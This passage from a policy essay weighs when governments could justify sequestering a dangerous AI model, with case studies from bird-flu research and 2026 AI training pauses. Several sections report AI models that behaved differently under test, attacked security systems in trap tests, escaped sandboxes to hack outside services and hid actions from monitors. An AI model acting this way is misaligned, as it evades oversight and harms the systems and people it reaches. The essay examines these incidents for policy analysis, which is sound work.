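The 77% figure also assumes that the two evaluators' errors are independent. They will not be if both evaluators use a test whose answers the model saw in training, run the same faulty scoring program, or rely on the same intelligence report. An evaluator who already knows the first result may also look harder for confirmation. If the second evaluator repeats 60% of the first's false alarms instead of 5%, the second evaluation flags 297 harmless models along with the 81 dangerous ones, and a model flagged by both evaluators has only a 21% chance of being dangerous.

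Secrecy probably makes independent confirmation harder. Few people have both the clearance and the skill to test an advanced model, and they are likely to know one another and share tools. Two agencies may therefore sign a classified finding that rests on one piece of work.

### How reliable the tests are

The error rates above are invented, and real ones are hard to establish. A medical laboratory can check its test on patients whose illness later became clear, but AI evaluators have no comparable set of models known to have caused a catastrophe.

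Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that reliable testing before release had become harder because models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected. If models perform worse when they recognise a test, the test catches fewer dangerous ones. If it catches 50% of them instead of 90%, the chance that a model which passed is dangerous rises from about 0.1% to 0.5%. In the invented case with r at 0.5, the higher figure is above the threshold, so a clean result would not be enough to decide the question.

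Tests can also overstate what a model can do. OpenAI's Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the test material during training (contamination). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. Astra still did much better than the previous model, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Those two are better evidence of its ability than the perfect score because Astra could not have learned them in training.

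Results about how a model behaves are harder to interpret than results about what it can do. OpenAI also set traps in a simulated environment to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra could be better behaved, as the company believes, or it could have recognised the trap, and an evaluator would need another check to tell which.

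Bengio and colleagues note that leading AI systems do well on some difficult tasks but fail on others that seem simpler, such as recovering from basic errors in long pieces of work. A model could therefore pass a test of each step in an attack and still be unable to carry out the whole attack. Evaluators who want to predict real harm should test the whole sequence where this is safe.

### "Cannot rule out" and the standards of proof

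Courts use different standards of proof for different decisions. In most civil cases, a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not (above 50%). American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence for some graver matters, such as ending a parent's rights, and lawyers often put this standard at around 75%. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges usually refuse to give that a number, but most people would put it above 90%.

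By these standards, one positive finding, which raises the probability to 15%, would not be enough to win a civil case. Two independent positive findings, which raise it to 77%, would be enough and might count as clear and convincing evidence, but they would not support a criminal conviction. The decision rule's thresholds of 0.4% and 4% are far below all three standards.

The civil and criminal standards differ because they reflect different views of which mistake is worse. The civil standard treats a wrong finding for either side as about equally bad, while the criminal standard treats convicting an innocent person as much worse than acquitting a guilty one. Failing to act on a catastrophic risk could be by far the worse mistake, which is a reason to accept a lower standard than a court would. Police can arrest someone on weaker evidence than a conviction requires, but they can't hold the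 suspect indefinitely on that evidence. A similar arrangement would suit sequestration, with a low standard for a hold of a few weeks and at least the civil standard for an order without an end date.

"Cannot rule out" is weaker than any of these standards. It means only that safety has not been proved, so an evaluator who has found nothing alarming can truthfully say it. In the example above, an evaluator could say it even of a model that passes its test, because the model still has about one chance in a thousand of being dangerous.

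On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its then-unreleased model Astra. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when told only the goal.

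On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. The company had more evidence than those words imply. Tests over the previous few days had shown a large improvement, and outside or internal experts had added their own assessments. OpenAI tightened security around the model, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that it also expanded its safety testing.

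On 1 September the company concluded that Astra did meet it, citing the V8 results and work by experts on a hardened browser and operating system. Astra had found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when somebody opened a web file. In the operating system, it had gone from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

Acting on "cannot rule out" therefore looks sensible in this case, and a firm conclusion followed only 25 days later. However, OpenAI judged its own model by its own rules. The evidence it published covered a browser and an operating system, which falls short of "many" critical systems, though it may have unreleased evidence. The V8 results also came from a version with the wider access planned for defensive work, not the standard product.

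Even the firm conclusion did not lead OpenAI to sequester Astra. The company judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that judgement, but its decision illustrates the difference between finding that a model is capable of serious attacks and finding that it will probably lead to a catastrophe.

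The finding that tests "could not rule out" a risk has been too common to serve as a trigger for sequestration. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If that finding had been enough for an indefinite order, governments could have sequestered leading models from several companies within a year.

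### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

American officials faced a similar decision about dangerous research in 2011, and their expert advisers changed their minds within four months. The research concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people and had not spread easily between them. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each mutated the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Scientists often study flu in ferrets because the illness resembles the human one. Before these experiments, nobody knew whether H5N1 could become able to spread between mammals.

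The US National Institutes of Health had funded both studies. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. White House security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the health department, which consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts. In *H5N1*, Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who served on the board, recalls hundreds of hours of closed discussion. Members debated how easily somebody could repeat the work, who could do it and what facilities they would need.

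In December 2011 the board advised the government to ask for publication of the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. The advice was unanimous but not binding. The board's members explained their reasons in an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They feared that a person, group or government could use the details to make a virus capable of starting a pandemic, and judged that the possible harm exceeded the benefits of publication. They called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. They also worried about an accident in another laboratory, though less than about deliberate misuse, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

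*Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes a dispute among experts over how deadly the virus was. By January 2012, laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, of which 340 (59%) were fatal. The virologist Peter Palese thought this rate was far too high because it counted only people ill enough to reach hospital, while others defended estimates of 30% to 80%. It was also uncertain whether a virus adapted to ferrets would spread the same way among people.

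In February 2012 WHO brought together 22 participants, who read the full papers under tight security. They agreed that publishing the papers with details removed was not workable, because no system existed for passing those details to the health officials and scientists around the world who needed them. Some participants added that a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing parts, since the methods were standard. The group preferred full publication after more work on safety and public explanation. It also saw no purpose in destroying the viruses, and advised leaving them in the secure laboratories that already held them.

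The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. Members talked to the researchers, heard unpublished data about the virus in nature and received a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) singles out the clarification that a mutated virus that spread through the air killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe. The same was true of the natural virus.

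This time the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not let anyone cause harm in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation on flu.

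The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper was immediately useful to someone who wanted to do harm, since his viruses seemed as dangerous as the strain they came from. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper, which used less virulent strains. They also doubted the benefits, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain in time, and focusing on these mutations might distract from others that mattered more in nature.

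Nearly every factor in the decision rule had shifted against restriction. The new facts about lethality made the harm look less likely and less severe, and the data's value for surveillance made withholding them more harmful. WHO's participants had also given reasons to think that removing the details would prevent little. Kenneth Berns, a board member quoted in *One Study, Two Paths*, stressed this last point, saying that the officials had found they "couldn't make redaction work" and that no agency was willing to take on the job. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

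The reversal doesn't prove that the December advice was wrong. Members had acted on what they knew, and it was worth waiting a few months to find out more. An indefinite restriction in December would have been much harder to defend, because some of the facts that changed the majority's view came from the researchers and from specialists in other countries. Members might never have learned those facts in a secret process that excluded such people. Short measures can also last longer than planned. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* records that the researchers announced their own voluntary pause for 60 days and ended it after a year.

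More information did not produce agreement either. The board was unanimous in December and divided in March, although all 18 voting members were considering the same papers. In its later report, the board acknowledged that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments". Officials who receive a unanimous finding about an AI model should ask whether the evaluators have considered the best case against that finding. Ehrlich would also limit a funding agency's role in judging research it has paid for, because the agency has a stake in the result. The same concern applies to an agency that hopes to use the AI model it is judging.

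### What a finding should contain

NSABB's later report listed four features of flu research that could justify restricting its publication: the virus could do substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures were poor, and misuse would take little extra knowledge or skill. The board left open whether research needed all four, and thought that one could be decisive if it was grave enough. The same features are a good start for AI, but an order to lock up a laboratory's work also needs evidence about probability and about what the lock would achieve. Before a finding can support an indefinite order, it should contain:

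- a description of the specific harm, how the model would bring it about, how large it would be and how soon it could happen
- an account of existing defences, and of what else a person would need besides the model to cause the harm
- a probability that the finding is right, given as a range, with the prior and the test's estimated error rates
- a separate estimate of how likely the harm is if the model can do what the evaluators believe
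- all the test results, including those that point the other way, with checks for contamination and for whether the model recognised the tests
- confirmation by a second evaluator using different data and methods, with a note of anything the two shared and any interest either has in the result
- an estimate of how much of the risk the lock would remove, allowing for stray copies and rival laboratories, and how quickly that share would fall
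- the cost of the order if the finding is wrong, including the loss of the model to defenders
- the developer's technical reply, as far as secrecy allows, and the reasons of any evaluator who disagrees
- the results that would overturn the finding, and a date for repeating the tests

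## Whether a milder measure would be enough

A finding could meet every requirement on that list and still not justify sequestration, because a pause in training or a ban on release might work nearly as well. Officials need to test whether sequestration is both necessary and proportionate. A measure is necessary if no milder one would be enough, and proportionate if its benefits justify the burdens it imposes.

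Sequestration can pass the necessity test but fail the proportionality test when a milder measure would remove almost as much risk. Suppose that a pause removes 45% of the risk and sequestration removes 50%. If officials set the target at 50%, sequestration is necessary because nothing milder reaches it. It may still be disproportionate, since the additional burden reduces the risk by only five more percentage points. An official who wanted to close a laboratory could pass the necessity test by setting the target high enough. The proportionality test is harder to pass if officials compare sequestration with the next milder measure rather than with doing nothing.

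### The extra gain over the next measure

To choose between two measures, officials can apply the basic decision rule to the differences between them. Sequestration is worth its extra cost if

p × (r₂ − r₁) × L > C₂ − C₁

where p is again the probability that the finding is right and L is the harm. The milder measure removes a share r₁ of the risk at a cost of C₁, and sequestration removes r₂ at a cost of C₂.

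In the invented case, the harm is $10 trillion and sequestration removes half the risk for $20 billion. Suppose a pause in training, with tighter security around the weights, would remove 45% of the risk for $2 billion. The pause is worthwhile if the chance that the finding is right exceeds about 0.044%. Sequestration would cost another $18 billion and, if the finding is right, prevent a further $500 billion of harm. It is worth choosing over the pause only if that chance exceeds 3.6% (18 divided by 500), nine times the 0.4% threshold that applied when the alternative was to do nothing. Officials who put the chance at 2% should therefore choose the pause, although they would be right to choose sequestration if the only alternative were to do nothing.

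The threshold depends heavily on how good the milder measure is:

| Share of the risk that the milder measure removes | Sequestration pays if the finding is at least this likely to be right | The same, if a correct finding leads to harm only one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.72% | 7.2% |
| 40% | 1.8% | 18% |
| 45% | 3.6% | 36% |
| 49% | 18% | never |

In the earlier example, one positive finding raised the probability of danger to 15%, and two independent findings raised it to 77%. With a milder measure that removes 45% of the risk, one finding would be enough if a dangerous model were certain to cause the harm. If the model had only a one-in-ten chance of causing it, officials would need both findings.

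Nobody can estimate these shares to within a few points. If the true figures are 40% and 55%, the threshold falls to 1.2%, and if both are 50%, sequestration is never the better choice. Percentages alone would be too easy to adjust, so officials should have to describe what sequestration would prevent that the milder measure would not, such as theft from a laboratory that has failed to secure its own network.

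They can also start with the milder measure and tighten it later, provided that the first measure includes a freeze on copying the weights.

### The measures in order of severity

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on who may see data | Outsiders training models on dangerous records | Models that have already learned from them |
| Need-to-know research | Methods spreading through the laboratory and beyond | Misuse by the few who know, and discovery elsewhere |
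| Suspended release | Misuse by customers | Theft, misuse by staff, and harm during internal use |
| Paused training | Further gains in the model's ability | Every existing copy |
| Sequestration | Use of everything in custody | Theft from the archive, stray copies and rivals' work |
| Destruction | Any use of the known copies, including study | Stray copies and rivals' work |

The measures are listed roughly by how much a laboratory loses, but duration can change the order. A company probably loses more from a year without sales than from two weeks without training. The measures also address different dangers, so a stricter one does not always protect against what a milder one would prevent. For example, a laboratory that has paused training may still be selling the model. Officials who want to stop both training and sales have to order both, and the laboratory might still lose far less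 than it would under sequestration.

### Limits on data

The most detailed proposal for the mildest of these measures comes from biology. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could learn from them. Level 0 contains the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers the general makeup of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Level 2 covers traits such as the ability to jump between species, and Level 3 covers what makes viruses that infect people spread, cause severe disease or resist treatment. Level 4 covers altered viruses that are more dangerous than the natural ones and come from families that could cause a human pandemic.

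The controls tighten with each level. Access to Level 1 data would be logged, Level 2 users would have to prove who they are, and Level 3 users would need approval for each use. At Level 4, screening would come first. At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, where they bring their code to the data and only checked results leave. This environment should also block the export of weights from models trained on the most hazardous material. Health researchers in England already use such an environment, OpenSAFELY, although not for large AI training runs.

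Some evidence suggests that withholding data works. Bloomfield and colleagues report that ESM3, a model of proteins, did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers left viral proteins out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model predicted the fitness of human viruses poorly.

Other experiments show how somebody could undo this. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), James Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people. It became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen, and at recognising variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. On the second task it scored 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model 1, so the recovered ability was weak. But anyone with the model and the sequences could attempt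 the same.

This is a good reason to control the data as well as leave them out of a model's training. But the proposal covers only new data, since existing data are already public, and its list of data types is preliminary. Some models also predict viral fitness from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels protect. If that approach improves, the levels will need revising.

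Data limits are rarely a substitute for sequestering an existing model, because the model has already learned from the data, but they could make a sequestration order much narrower. If the danger comes from one set of experimental records, a custodian could hold those and return everything else. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift data limits for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when doctors and vaccine makers need the data most.

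### Need-to-know research

OpenAI's reported limits on cryptography research apply to what staff may ask and know. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* first reported the limits, and CzechCrunch's *Může AI roztavit internet?* dates the internal message to 12 November 2026. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". He compared it with two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the web. Developers issued emergency patches for those flaws in October.

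Need-to-know research gives defenders time to repair a flaw before attackers learn of it. Banks, for example, have to test a repair with their payment processors before they can install it. But the PHP case shows that this time may be short. Researchers at the security firm Calif found the flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, found them separately. If the first team had kept quiet, the flaws would have stayed secret only until the second team found them. Secrecy is therefore useful only if somebody is repairing the flaw in the meantime.

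Anthropic chose to publish in a related case. On 30 November it released four theoretical papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers, with results found by an unreleased Claude model. CzechCrunch reports that the company sent drafts to cryptographers two weeks earlier and informed the US government before publication. Many experts still called the release confusing. Anthropic maintains that the results have no practical effect on today's security systems, which made publishing them much easier to justify than publishing a working attack.

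When the danger is a mathematical result, it is more direct to restrict who may know it and give early warning to the people who must repair the damage. Sequestering accelerators adds little in such a case.

### Suspended release

Developers limited the release of several models in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected technology and security firms because of the model's hacking ability, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly following Anthropic's lead in restricting access to powerful cybersecurity AI*. In June, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the administration had approved. Associated Press' *OpenAI limits its newest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying this should not become "the long-term default". The suspension of Fable 5 that month was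 harsher, because customers lost a model they already had. In November, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models while its safeguards caught up.

One clear advantage of a limited release over sequestration is that defenders can still use the model. The firms that received Mythos Preview could use it to find their own weaknesses before an attacker did.

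### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also hacked four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name. OpenAI responded by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that could run code or reach the internet. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, of the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the largest planned run was still on hold on 19 August, while smaller ones continued.

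Work restarted in stages, as OpenAI isolated untrusted code, tightened its networks and assessed each task separately. The company also expanded its monitoring, which it estimates adds 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. When an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they cannot, they should pause the activity.

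Despite the repairs, a research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the restart date as 1 October. Before then, the company had built offline environments, described in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. Some agents reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found, then said it knew of no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a harder one.

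OpenAI decided for itself that the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier that year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

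Reuters reports that Anthropic blamed the Claude break-ins that led to its summer pause on a misconfigured test environment run by a third party. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning on unreleased models in its riskier training environments for several weeks. It restarted most of this training after adding a classifier to flag suspicious behaviour. On 31 August, Anthropic explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that some environments would stay closed until somebody had reviewed them by hand, and that others needed a better classifier.

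Anthropic's next delay was a precaution. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the first and broadest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage giving the main purposes as better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as people intend. Smaller research projects continue, and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, a condition that nobody outside the company can easily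 check.

Most of these pauses followed faults in the systems around a model, such as a badly configured network. A pause gives engineers time to repair such faults, which they can do within weeks. They cannot remove a model's ability to devise attacks in the same way, so sequestration is easiest to justify when the existing weights are dangerous and the laboratory cannot secure them on its own premises.

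Sealing the machines may also be necessary when officials do not trust the laboratory. All these pauses were voluntary, and outsiders had to trust much of what the companies said about them. Sealed machines are easier to check, but officials could get that assurance by sealing them for a few weeks rather than indefinitely.

### The gain-of-function pause, 2014–17

An American pause on virus research shows that a measure milder than sequestration can also drag on. On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them through the air. Federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and H5N1 samples that year, and forgotten smallpox vials had turned up in Maryland.

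The pause restricted only new funding. Officials asked researchers who already had funding, public or private, to stop voluntarily, and nobody took away their viruses or equipment. The pause did not cover testing natural strains unless the tests were likely to make them more dangerous. Agencies could also exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

The exemptions mattered because the government later judged that nearly half of the projects it had stopped should have continued. The pause initially halted 21 projects, and over the next three years the National Institutes of Health let 10 of them resume, five on influenza and five on MERS. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so scientists had been adapting the virus to mice to test drugs and vaccines, and the pause had interrupted some of that work.

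The pause had no end date and was to last until the government adopted a new policy on such research. A contractor, Gryphon Scientific, wrote an analysis of the risks and benefits of more than 1,000 pages. NSABB, the advisory board that had reviewed the bird flu papers, made its recommendations in May 2016. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, after 38 months, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing such experiments before funding them. In 2018 the department approved influenza projects by Kawaoka's and Fouchier's teams without announcing it, and the public learned of the approvals from *Science* in 2019.

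The rules have remained unsettled. The Biden administration issued a broader policy in 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until his administration replaced the policy, and he set a 120-day deadline for the replacement. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy.

Nobody can tell whether the 2014 pause prevented an accident, because it covered few projects and there was nothing to compare them with. Its drawbacks are easier to see, and they would probably have been greater if officials had seized the viruses. A scientist who received an exemption could resume work with the samples in the freezer, but after a seizure would also have had to persuade the custodian to return them.

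### The loss of defensive and safety work

The same drawback underlies a general objection to sequestration, that it stops people from using a dangerous model to protect others or to learn how to make it safe. Even the training pauses interrupted some of this work. In August, many of OpenAI's tasks involving Astra were waiting for secure environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first to shorten the interruption.

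The decision rule can take this loss into account. Suppose that sequestration lowers the risk by five percentage points more than a pause would, but the loss of defensive work adds three points back. The net gain is two points, worth $200 billion if the finding is right, and the threshold rises from 3.6% to 9%. If the loss adds back five points or more, the extra $18 billion brings no net reduction in risk.

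Those who favour sequestration can reply that the custodian could let some work continue, as the American government did with the MERS projects. A trusted research environment would let approved defenders use a model without taking its weights away. Anthropic already separates safety work from model development in a small way. It is trying out a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may help develop later ones, but safety work can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use.

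This reply is good, but using the model for defence carries risks. Running the model exposes its weights in memory, and every additional user is another person who could leak or misuse them. Defensive and offensive work also overlap, since a program that finds flaws for a defender can find them for an attacker. A custodian would probably have to approve a few teams for specific tasks and accept that defence will be slower than it was before the order.

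### Rivals who carry on

Another objection is that rivals will build the same thing anyway. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress but warned that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still describes a full stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He also runs a company that would lose heavily from a pause, though he has accepted a delay of at least six weeks.

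Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks many years of slower progress are needed to make the risk very small. The American lead is far too short to allow for that, so he expects an agreement will probably be necessary. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

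Both sources discuss the whole field. Sequestering one laboratory's work gives up less but also protects less, because other American companies would carry on. It might even preserve a national lead if a rival state would otherwise steal the weights. Six months of extra protection could be worthwhile if defenders used the time to repair the systems the model can attack.

How much rivals matter also depends on the danger. If the finding is that people could misuse the model for cyberattacks, a rival's progress is a reason to let defenders use it under supervision before the rival's version arrives. But a competitor's progress does not make it safer to run a model that nobody can control. Amodei accepts something similar about AI in general, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A finding that nobody can control the model would also give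 the government a strong reason to warn the rival, even if the warning revealed part of the classified finding.

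## Who could lawfully order it

Even if officials had a strong finding and no milder measure would be enough, they would still need legal authority to take a company's property. In the United States, no existing statute clearly lets them take both a laboratory's data and its hardware because a model is dangerous. Several statutes provide some of that authority, and officials in a hurry would be tempted to interpret one of them too broadly.

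### A president acting without a statute

On 8 April 1952, hours before a national steel strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman believed that a halt in production would endanger American troops fighting in Korea. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and the majority found that neither gave him that power.

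The Defense Production Act of 1950 already let the government requisition property, but Truman's lawyers thought its procedure too slow for the crisis. The Court did not accept that as an excuse. Congress let the Act's requisition provisions lapse in 1953.

Judges now rely most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the action went against Congress's wishes. Sequestering an AI laboratory without a statute would probably fall in the second category. The laboratory's lawyers would argue that the order belongs in the third, because Congress once gave presidents a general power to requisition property and then let it expire.

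The government's best reply would be that a president can act alone in a sudden emergency. Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman, accepted this for grave emergencies in which Congress had set no procedure. If a model were already disabling power stations, that argument might justify seizing its servers for a few days. It would be a much weaker argument for keeping them for years, since Congress would have had time to legislate.

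### What existing American statutes cover

The remaining parts of the Defense Production Act let the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether this and other laws could be used to license AI models or classify AI research. Mark and Scher accept that advanced chips might count as scarce materials under the Act, but not that weights could, since anyone can copy them. They also argue that Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies for defence rather than to restrict them. Sequestration fits that purpose even less well than licensing does, because nobody can use sealed chips. Scher's institute favours a halt to frontier AI, so his reluctance to rely on the Act is more persuasive than an AI company's would be.

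The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 goes furthest. Once the president has declared a national emergency, he can "prevent or prohibit" the use or transfer of any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Treasury uses this power to freeze the assets of people under sanctions. The owners keep their title but can't use or transfer the property without a licence, which is close to sequestration in place. A declared emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents routinely do, and they have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since.

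The emergency must concern a threat with its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". Foreign spies trying to steal a model's weights would qualify, but an American model that escaped its developer's control in an American data centre would not, unless officials could show some foreign cause. Officials would also have to show a foreign interest in the property. Courts have read "interest" broadly in terrorism cases, and AI companies have foreign investors, but owning shares in a company may not give someone an interest in its weights. The Act also protects the import and export of "information or informational materials", and a laboratory would certainly cite those words to defend its data. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act's power to regulate imports does not include tariffs, which suggests that the justices would not read the Act broadly here either.

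The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers the "export, reexport, and in-country transfer" of sensitive items, where "in-country" means within a foreign country. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement with no end date, and can apply it to a single company by letter. It can also stop a laboratory from showing controlled technology to foreign nationals on its staff. These powers were enough to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. However, they only restrict who may receive an item, so the owner may keep it. A laboratory that employed only Americans and kept its model in the United States could continue training it.

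The Atomic Energy Act has the strongest secrecy rule in American law. It restricts "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, along with data on making nuclear material and using it to produce energy. Such information is "born secret", meaning that it is restricted from the moment somebody thinks of it, even in a private laboratory, until the government declassifies it. If a model could produce workable bomb designs, officials might argue that its weights contain restricted data. But most findings about AI would concern cyberattacks, biology or loss of control, which the definition doesn't cover.

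Another part of the same Act is a better model for sequestration because Congress settled in advance what officials could take, when they could take it and who would pay. If Congress declares a war or national emergency, the government may enter licensed nuclear plants, recover nuclear material and operate the plants, but it must pay just compensation for any damage it causes.

Investigators can also seize data and hardware under an ordinary search warrant if they have probable cause to believe that these are evidence of a crime. They could use a warrant quickly against a laboratory whose model had broken into other companies' systems. But building a dangerous model is not in itself a crime, and the owner can ask a court to return the property once the government no longer needs it for the case.

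| Power | Data | Hardware | Duration | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Information only | Arguably | While defence needs the supplies | Meant to provide supplies, not to withhold them |
| Emergency economic powers | Probably, with an exception for information | Yes | One year at a time, renewable | Needs a foreign threat and a foreign interest |
| Export controls | Transfers to foreigners | Exports | No set limit | The owner can still use the model at home |
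| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear data only | Licensed nuclear plants only | Secrecy lasts until declassification | Does not cover most dangers from AI |
| Search warrant | Yes, as evidence | Yes, as evidence | Until the case no longer needs it | Needs a suspected crime |

A plausible reading of an old statute may not be enough to authorise a sequestration order. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of major economic or political significance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that a licensing scheme for AI would raise such a question, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. An order against one laboratory would affect far fewer companies, so the government could argue that this requirement does not apply. That argument would be hard to win if the laboratory were one of the three or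 four largest.

### Whether weights, code and notes are speech

An order covering accelerators raises few free-speech problems, but one covering data may conflict with the First Amendment. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. They rely on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who challenged a rule requiring a government licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal trial court held in 1996 that his source code, the version that people can read, was speech, and a panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999.

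The 1999 panel left open whether object code, the version of a program that normally only machines read, is protected. Mark and Scher read the decision as denying that protection, and they compare weights to object code. The appeal court then withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before any rehearing. The comparison may still be right, but it is an argument by analogy rather than a precedent. A laboratory could reply that researchers study weights to learn how models work, and that some developers publish them for that purpose.

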